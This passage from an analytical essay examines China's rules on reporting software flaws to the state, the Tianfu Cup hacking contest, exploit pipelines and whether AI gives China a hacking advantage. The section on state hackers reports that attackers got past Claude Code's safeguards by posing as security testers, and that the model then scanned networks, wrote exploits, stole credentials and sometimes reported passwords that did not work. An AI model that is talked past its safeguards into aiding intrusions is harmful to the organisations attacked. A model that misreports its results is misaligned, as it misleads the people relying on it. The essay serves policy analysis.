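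The MSS also gets flaws from companies that partner with its vulnerability database. To join the top tier of partners, a company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for partners in all three tiers and found that together they must employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 must be critical. The database does not credit flaws to the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they meet or exceed these quotas.

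In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the MSS's database was slow to publish some of the most serious flaws, and concluded that the MSS was probably passing them to its hackers first. The database's monthly reports stopped in the same month as that finding, and the MSS removed historical data from the site.

The evidence is thinner for the 2021 rules. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and thought the rules were a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso concede early in their study that less than a year of data does not make a trend, but in their conclusion they cite the same increase as a sign that hacking teams are using the reports. They add that the organisations with access "would be negligent" not to. That is a sensible guess, but they did not trace any flaw from the ministry to an attack. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review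 Commission nonetheless states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future is more careful in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, judging that the rules, contests and contractors together "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

How long a flaw stays useful depends partly on whether the software's maker hears about it. A flaw can last for years if the maker never does, but may be useful for only weeks if the state and the maker learn about it together. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, and argue from this that collecting reports does little for defence. Quick patching also limits a flaw's value for attack, although many users install patches late.

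Their most worrying figures concern industrial control systems. CNVD published a few hundred flaws in such systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. They reason that if the ministry had told the makers about the flaws, the makers would have patched them and CNVD would have published them. This assumes that researchers kept finding and reporting as many flaws as before, but some may have stopped volunteering them. One foreign company's experience supports their reading. It was sending its own flaws to the ministry's database but received no reports in return, and the reports it received from China fell sharply.

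China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rules are meant to prevent leaks and "explicitly support" giving information directly to makers, including foreign ones. The system may also help Chinese security companies learn to detect attacks before a patch exists, if they can read all the reports. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that they can. Foreigners cannot check, because the system's site is open only during the day and only to Chinese citizens with a local phone number.

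Western agencies also keep zero-days. Greg Austin, a consultant on Chinese cyber policy, cited to Bloomberg the hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers released in 2016, allegedly after stealing them from the NSA. But China also compels private companies to report the flaws they find. "The NSA doesn't force us to disclose anything along those lines," Childs said.

### Did Chinese spies use the prize-winning iPhone exploit?

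The exploit that won the first Tianfu Cup is the best-documented example of a contest exploit being used in an attack. Zhao called it Chaos. It could take over an up-to-date iPhone as soon as the owner visited a malicious web page. He demonstrated it on 17 November 2018, and Apple fixed the flaw on 22 January 2019.

In August 2019 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, revealed that attackers had been hacking iPhones through a small set of websites. One of the attackers' five methods used Zhao's flaw. Google did not name the attackers or the victims, but news reports soon identified the victims as Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority whom the Chinese state has detained and watched on a huge scale. According to Fortune (2019), Apple then said that the attack had involved fewer than a dozen websites focused on the Uyghur community and had lasted two months, not two years as Google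 had alleged.

The claim that the exploit used against Uyghurs came from the contest rests mainly on a 2021 article in MIT Technology Review. According to the article, the US detected the attack through surveillance, collected the full details of the exploit and found that it matched Chaos, the contest exploit. The US told Apple, which had been tracking the attack and had reached the same conclusion. US officials believed that someone had quickly handed Chaos to Chinese intelligence. Apple and Google declined to comment, and the article doesn't name its sources for the match.

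Google's own account is less conclusive. Beer (2019), in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5*, called the case a "three way collision" between the attackers, Zhao and the Google researcher Brandon Azad. Azad had found the flaw independently and reported it to Apple on 6 December, less than three weeks after the contest. The flaw was not hard to find, because Apple had added an unfinished feature to the iPhone's software in 2014, and any developer who tried to use it as intended would have crashed the phone. The attackers could therefore have found it without Zhao's help, as Azad did.

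But the exploits offer better clues about copying than the discovery of the flaw does. To exploit this flaw, an attacker has to fill part of the phone's memory with objects of a certain kind. Zhao and the attackers both used the same type of object, created with identical settings, while Azad used a different type. Two skilled teams might arrive at the same method independently, but the similarity makes copying more likely, and it fits what the US officials told MIT Technology Review.

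Zhao denied any involvement. He said he could not remember who had received his code after the contest, and suggested that the attackers had probably used it after Apple's patch. Threatpost pointed out that Google and Apple had both documented attacks before the patch. Beer said the attackers' code also stopped working at the iPhone software version that contained the fix.

Together, this evidence makes it likely that the attackers had Zhao's exploit. How they got it is unknown. The 2018 notice provided an official route, but Zhao's employer or the contest's organisers could also have passed it on, and Chinese law obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services when asked. Beer found that the attackers already had a working way into iPhones, built on other zero-days, and thought they had switched because the new one was more reliable.

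Apple did learn of the flaw and credited both Zhao and Azad when it released the fix. A flaw can evidently reach the software's maker and spies at the same time, and in this case the spies had about two months to use it.

### Exchange, VMware and the i-SOON chats

The other known case of quick exploitation came after the 2021 Tianfu Cup, where contestants broke into Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. Three days later, attackers were exploiting an Exchange flaw from the contest. An unrelated team is very unlikely to have found the same flaw that week. But the short gap does not prove that the flaw was handed over at the contest, because the contestants or their employers could have shared the exploit beforehand, or the attackers could have had it for some time before anyone noticed. Without a comparison of the two exploits like Beer's, the argument for a link depends on timing.

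A statement from VMware, whose software runs virtual machines, is weaker evidence. The company said that researchers had reported flaws from the contest to the Chinese government, but later withdrew the statement. Even the original statement was only about who had received the flaws. The rules already required researchers to tell the state, and VMware also knew about the flaws and could fix them.

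In leaked chats from i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the logs, told Bloomberg that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The request shows that people in the industry expected the ministry to have the exploits, but not that it handed any over. Chats about exploits passed to the eastern province of Jiangsu are more useful evidence because they concern a transfer, but they are second-hand talk among a contractor's staff and don't establish what anyone did with the exploits.

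Cary told Bloomberg that the 2018 notice meant in practice that flaws "were passed to the state for use in operations". The cases support the claim that flaws were passed to the state, since the rules require it and the chats suggest that the industry took it for granted. There are two good public examples of flaws being used in operations, both from a contest where entrants broke into Windows, Ubuntu, iOS, Exchange, Chrome, Safari, Adobe Reader, Asus routers and several virtualisation products in 2021 alone. The real number may well be higher, because successful espionage often goes unnoticed.

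### The Tianfu Cup since 2021

The 2021 Tianfu Cup paid $1.9 million, according to a SecurityWeek report quoted in Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. In 2023 the organisers shifted the contest's targets towards Chinese products, such as Huawei and Xiaomi phones. Benincasa linked the wider shift in Chinese contests to "Delete America", Beijing's policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic products. That policy would give the state a strong reason to have its best hackers test those products. The Tianfu Cup did not take place in 2024 or 2025.

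The Tianfu Cup returned on 29 and 30 January 2026 under the MPS, according to VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*. The targets again included foreign products, such as the iPhone 17, Windows 11, Chrome and security equipment from Palo Alto Networks. The prize pool was one million yuan, about $140,000, which is less than Zhao won for Chaos alone. The contest's website blocked foreign visitors before the event and went offline afterwards, and the organisers published no results.

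VPN Central concludes that the makers received no reports and that the state probably kept the exploits. The lack of published results does not establish either point, but it does mean that the makers did not get the warning that earlier contests gave. In 2018, anyone could read that a contestant had broken into an iPhone, so Apple at least knew there was a flaw to look for.

The small prizes also suggest that the contest's purpose has changed. An exploit like Chaos can sell for millions of dollars, so a share of one million yuan gives researchers little reason to reveal one. The government no longer needs large prizes to collect flaws, because companies have had to report them since 2021. One new event asked entrants to reproduce known vulnerabilities, which tests skill but yields no zero-days. Another was for AI agents that search for vulnerabilities on their own.

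## Does all this give China an advantage in AI-enabled hacking?

China was holding contests between automatic hacking programs long before the recent one for AI agents. Cary's most direct claim about AI and hacking is in *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), which counted at least seven such contests in China since 2017, compared with one in the United States, in 2016. He saw the Chinese contests as a sustained state effort to automate finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities.

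### One American contest and at least seven Chinese ones

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, ran the American contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. One hundred teams entered, according to *AIs as Computer Hackers*, a 2022 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Seven reached the final in Las Vegas, where their machines had ten hours to attack each other's software and repair their own. The organisers used custom programs that nobody had analysed before. Machines earned points for successful attacks and for patching their own flaws without slowing the software down.

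These systems combine several techniques. A *fuzzer* feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. *Symbolic execution* treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would send the program down a particular path, but a large program has too many paths to check them all. Other components then try to turn a crash into an exploit or rewrite the faulty code.

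The winner, Mayhem, came from a Carnegie Mellon University team. It then entered a capture-the-flag contest against 14 human teams, was ahead of two of them for a while and finished last. DARPA never planned a second contest and moved the research on automatic exploits and patches into separate programmes.

Chinese officials drew a different lesson. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at an industry ministry think tank, called Mayhem's brief lead the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", referring to the program that had beaten a Go champion that year. In 2017 he urged China to speed up work on robots for attack, defence and repair.

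The first Chinese contest took place in Wuhan late that year, under the MSS's 13th Bureau, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Education. Teams even copied the lights and coloured trim of the American server racks. Only three of the 22 teams came from abroad, and one of those had reached DARPA's final. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology won. The standard of the entries was uneven, and one of Cary's sources said a Chinese team had copied code published by an entrant in the American contest.

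The PLA soon took over some of the contests. Its Information Engineering University helped oversee one at the 2019 Qiang Wang Cup, and in 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's weapons-development department managed another, the Zongheng Cup. That event also had mixed teams, in which an automated system supported two people. Cary thought overseeing contests would help the PLA spot the best tools and recruits. He expected state hackers to adopt tools from these contests, as they had adopted exploits from others, but he named no case in which they had adopted such a tool.

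Cary also acknowledged that no one had yet built a complete tool. Software companies widely used automatic flaw-finding but did not trust machines to patch their products, and most exploits still needed a person. The number of contests is a poor measure of progress on these problems, and Cary gave no scores to show that the Chinese systems were improving. First prize was about $50,000, which would not pay for one researcher in the United States, though he argued that political pressure on Chinese universities and companies made up for it. He concluded that the United States might need to invest more to "maintain any lead over China", but did not claim that China was already ahead.

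Schneier had not known about the Chinese contests until he read Cary's report. In 2016 he had guessed that machines would routinely beat human hackers within about a decade, and he found it inexplicable that DARPA had stopped testing whether they could. He now expected the PLA to find out first. He was sure that most of the Chinese entrants used modern machine learning, which none of the teams in DARPA's 2016 contest had, but he admitted that few details of the Chinese events were available.

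DARPA did return to the subject with the AI Cyber Challenge, which asked teams to build systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Team Atlanta, which included Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) cites the contest, which rewarded repair rather than attack, as an example of how American public money for AI in this field goes mostly to defence. But attackers also have to find a flaw first, so the results are relevant to both attack and defence.

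### From investment to advantage

Cary argues more broadly that China's investment in people and research makes its hackers more capable, which may give China an advantage. In his 2022 testimony, Cary called talent and research "critical" to the expansion of China's cyber capabilities. He saw no adequate way to separate Chinese universities from the state, so he recommended that the United States strengthen its own training and attract specialists from abroad.

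His counts of AI classes, cyber ranges and contests all measure the first step, so a country could lead on all of them and still have less capable hackers.

Some other figures come closer to measuring results. Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, cites a 2023 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which found that Chinese state hackers had exploited more zero-days than those of any other country. He also reports that contestants at the 2021 Tianfu Cup demonstrated 30 successful exploits against American products, 40 per cent more than were demonstrated at Pwn2Own that year. Both figures are signs of real strength, but neither shows that AI made any difference. Mandiant can also count only detected attacks, so a country with stealthier hackers would look weaker than it is.

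Benincasa's own data also weaken the case for mass training. Chinese researchers found 27 per cent of the flaws that outsiders reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android programme between 2017 and 2023, but a handful of people found many of those. After the researcher Yuki Chen left Qihoo 360 in 2020 to co-found Cyber Kunlun, Qihoo's reports to Microsoft fell sharply and Cyber Kunlun's rose. Chen made more than 60 per cent of Cyber Kunlun's reports over the next three years. According to Uren, one man made nearly all the reports from another Qihoo team, 360 Alpha.

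Thousands of extra graduates may therefore add very little to China's supply of the best exploits. Large contests could still help the state find another researcher like Chen, and it also needs many people with less skill to use what the best ones discover. Benincasa describes a system in which elite researchers find zero-days, government agencies collect them and contractors carry out the attacks. Mass training probably does more to increase the scale of Chinese hacking than to improve the quality of its best work.

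### How the two countries buy exploits

DeSombre Bernsen compared how the American and Chinese governments obtain exploits, using about thirty interviews and public data. An exploit for a widely used product can take six to 18 months to develop. In the United States, small firms and individual researchers do much of this work, but security clearances and audits make it hard for them to sell directly to the government, so they go through large defence contractors or middlemen. A former White House cyber official told her that a researcher might sell a flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay between $750,000 and $1 million for it. Some agencies will not say which products they want to break into, so a firm can spend months on an exploit that nobody buys.

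In China, provincial and city police bureaus buy directly from local companies and often pay them to do the hacking as well. American agencies highly value stealth, but Chinese hackers face few consequences when exposed and keep using an exploit after others have discovered it. DeSombre Bernsen, drawing partly on a January 2025 interview with Cary, describes a system in which elite teams get a zero-day first and weaker teams get it later.

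Her main example is a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, separate from the one at that year's Tianfu Cup. A Chinese group began exploiting it in January 2021, two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day. This pattern fits deliberate sharing, but the groups could also have got the exploit from one another or from a common supplier.

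Her comparison is stronger on the American side. In Risky Business' *Comparing the American and Chinese 0day Pipelines*, Uren called that half "excellent" because she had interviewed people who work in the American market. For China, she had to rely more on leaks and outside analysts. She also compares average attendance at China's ten largest national contests, more than 11,000, with 2,000 at the biggest US government-backed one, but the Chinese figure comes from Cary and Benincasa's inflated attendance counts. The United States has more registered teams than any other country on CTFtime, a contest-tracking website popular mainly in the West.

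DeSombre Bernsen concludes that China "leans forward on AI in cyber operations", but her public evidence is thin. She cites a Huawei program that has mostly fixed flaws in Linux, which is defensive work, and Chinese groups that used language models to make deepfakes for disinformation, which is not hacking. She also cites Cary's study of AI research at six universities, so her report does not independently support his argument on this point. She recommends that the United States expand its research on automating exploits, and discloses that her husband manages one of the DARPA programmes concerned.

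### What Qihoo 360's AI has found

A better test of Cary's forecast came in 2026. In April the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. One of them, the browser maker Mozilla, said the model had helped it find more than 270 flaws in Firefox.

Later that month Benincasa published an analysis of similar claims by Qihoo 360, which Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The company said that its AI system had found close to 1,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities. More than 50 were of high severity, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, and they affected products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. Qihoo also said the system had contributed to about half of the flaws that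 its winning team identified at the 2026 Tianfu Cup. The third-placed team reportedly made similar claims about AI, according to it-daily's *Do the Chinese now have their own Claude Mythos?*

At least one of Qihoo's claims is doubtful. The company said its AI had found a flaw in the core of Windows, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding it. Benincasa thought the system significant but not yet equal to Mythos in reasoning. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but does not do the whole search alone. He thought China's rules on reporting flaws to the state might matter more than the technical comparison.

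In June Qihoo's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a newer system, Tulongfeng, as the "Chinese Mythos". He said it had found 3,432 flaws and that the government had confirmed 105 of them (about three per cent), according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*. The others may be real flaws that officials had not yet checked, but the smaller number is safer to use.

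Zhou also conceded that Chinese systems were 20 to 30 per cent less capable than American ones. Resilience Media (2026), citing Reuters, reported that at the same conference he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that had given the United States a strategic advantage. He had a reason to stress the threat, because he was arguing that China needed its own equivalent. Even so, he heads a company with close ties to the Chinese state, and he was saying that the United States was ahead. Five years earlier, Cary had warned of a Chinese lead.

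### How far behind are Chinese models?

Outside tests also show Chinese models behind, but only by months. Most of these tests cover *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

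The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has started to widen again. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

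None of this directly measures the gap between China and the United States. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, and the best open model happened to be Chinese. Companies or agencies in both countries may have stronger models that they keep private. American hackers can download GLM-5.3, and Chinese hackers can try to get accounts with American AI companies. An operation also depends on things that model tests don't cover, such as a stock of unreported flaws and existing access to the target.

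A six-month lag matters most in the race for zero-days, because whoever has the better model can find a flaw first and patch or exploit it. It matters less when the target is slow to install updates. Epoch also reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

In 2021, Cary wrote that most exploits still required hands-on work. A Chinese model can now do some of that work cheaply, and it suits hackers who are content to use known flaws. But it gives China no exclusive advantage, because Z.ai has released it to everyone. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) makes a similar point about open models in general and agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is too late to keep AI hacking tools out of the wrong hands.

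### Have Chinese state hackers used AI in attacks?

The clearest public case involves an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They got past the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

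Claude then scanned networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Anthropic did not publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check who was responsible.

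If Anthropic is right about the group, Chinese state hackers were quick to adopt automation once it worked, as Cary had expected. But they used a commercial product from San Francisco and did not need the robot contests or Chinese university research. The exercises recorded by CyberPeace's leaked system could one day give China a more homegrown way to get the same ability.

### Do trained hackers still matter?

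In *The Offensive Cyber Industry and U.S.-China Relations with Winnona Bernsen* (DeSombre Bernsen, Sherman and Patja, 2025), DeSombre Bernsen said the size of China's workforce might matter because the search for vulnerabilities is "highly manual" and does not scale easily, which gives a country with more people an edge.

This argument is weaker than it was in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the number of disclosed flaws had jumped after Mythos appeared, a sign that AI was finding them in large numbers. According to it-daily, the leader of Qihoo's Tianfu Cup team said that AI had gone from "an auxiliary tool to the core engine of vulnerability discovery". If AI can do more of the search for flaws, China gains less from having more trainees, and access to the best models matters more.

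Skilled people are still needed, however. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes interviews with contestants at that May's event, all of whom had used language models. Many had used AI to look for flaws and reported a high rate of false alarms, so someone still had to work out which flaws were real. None reported using Mythos, and a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes.

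The Trend Micro researcher who questioned them thought the *harness*, the software that directs a model and gives it tools, might matter more than the model. Qihoo took a similar approach with Tulongfeng, which combines several models with the company's two decades of security experience. Building a good harness takes people who understand both AI and hacking, the combination Cary looked for in university courses in 2021. But a small team can build a harness that thousands of operators can use, so a country may need far fewer of these people than his argument about each year's graduates implied.
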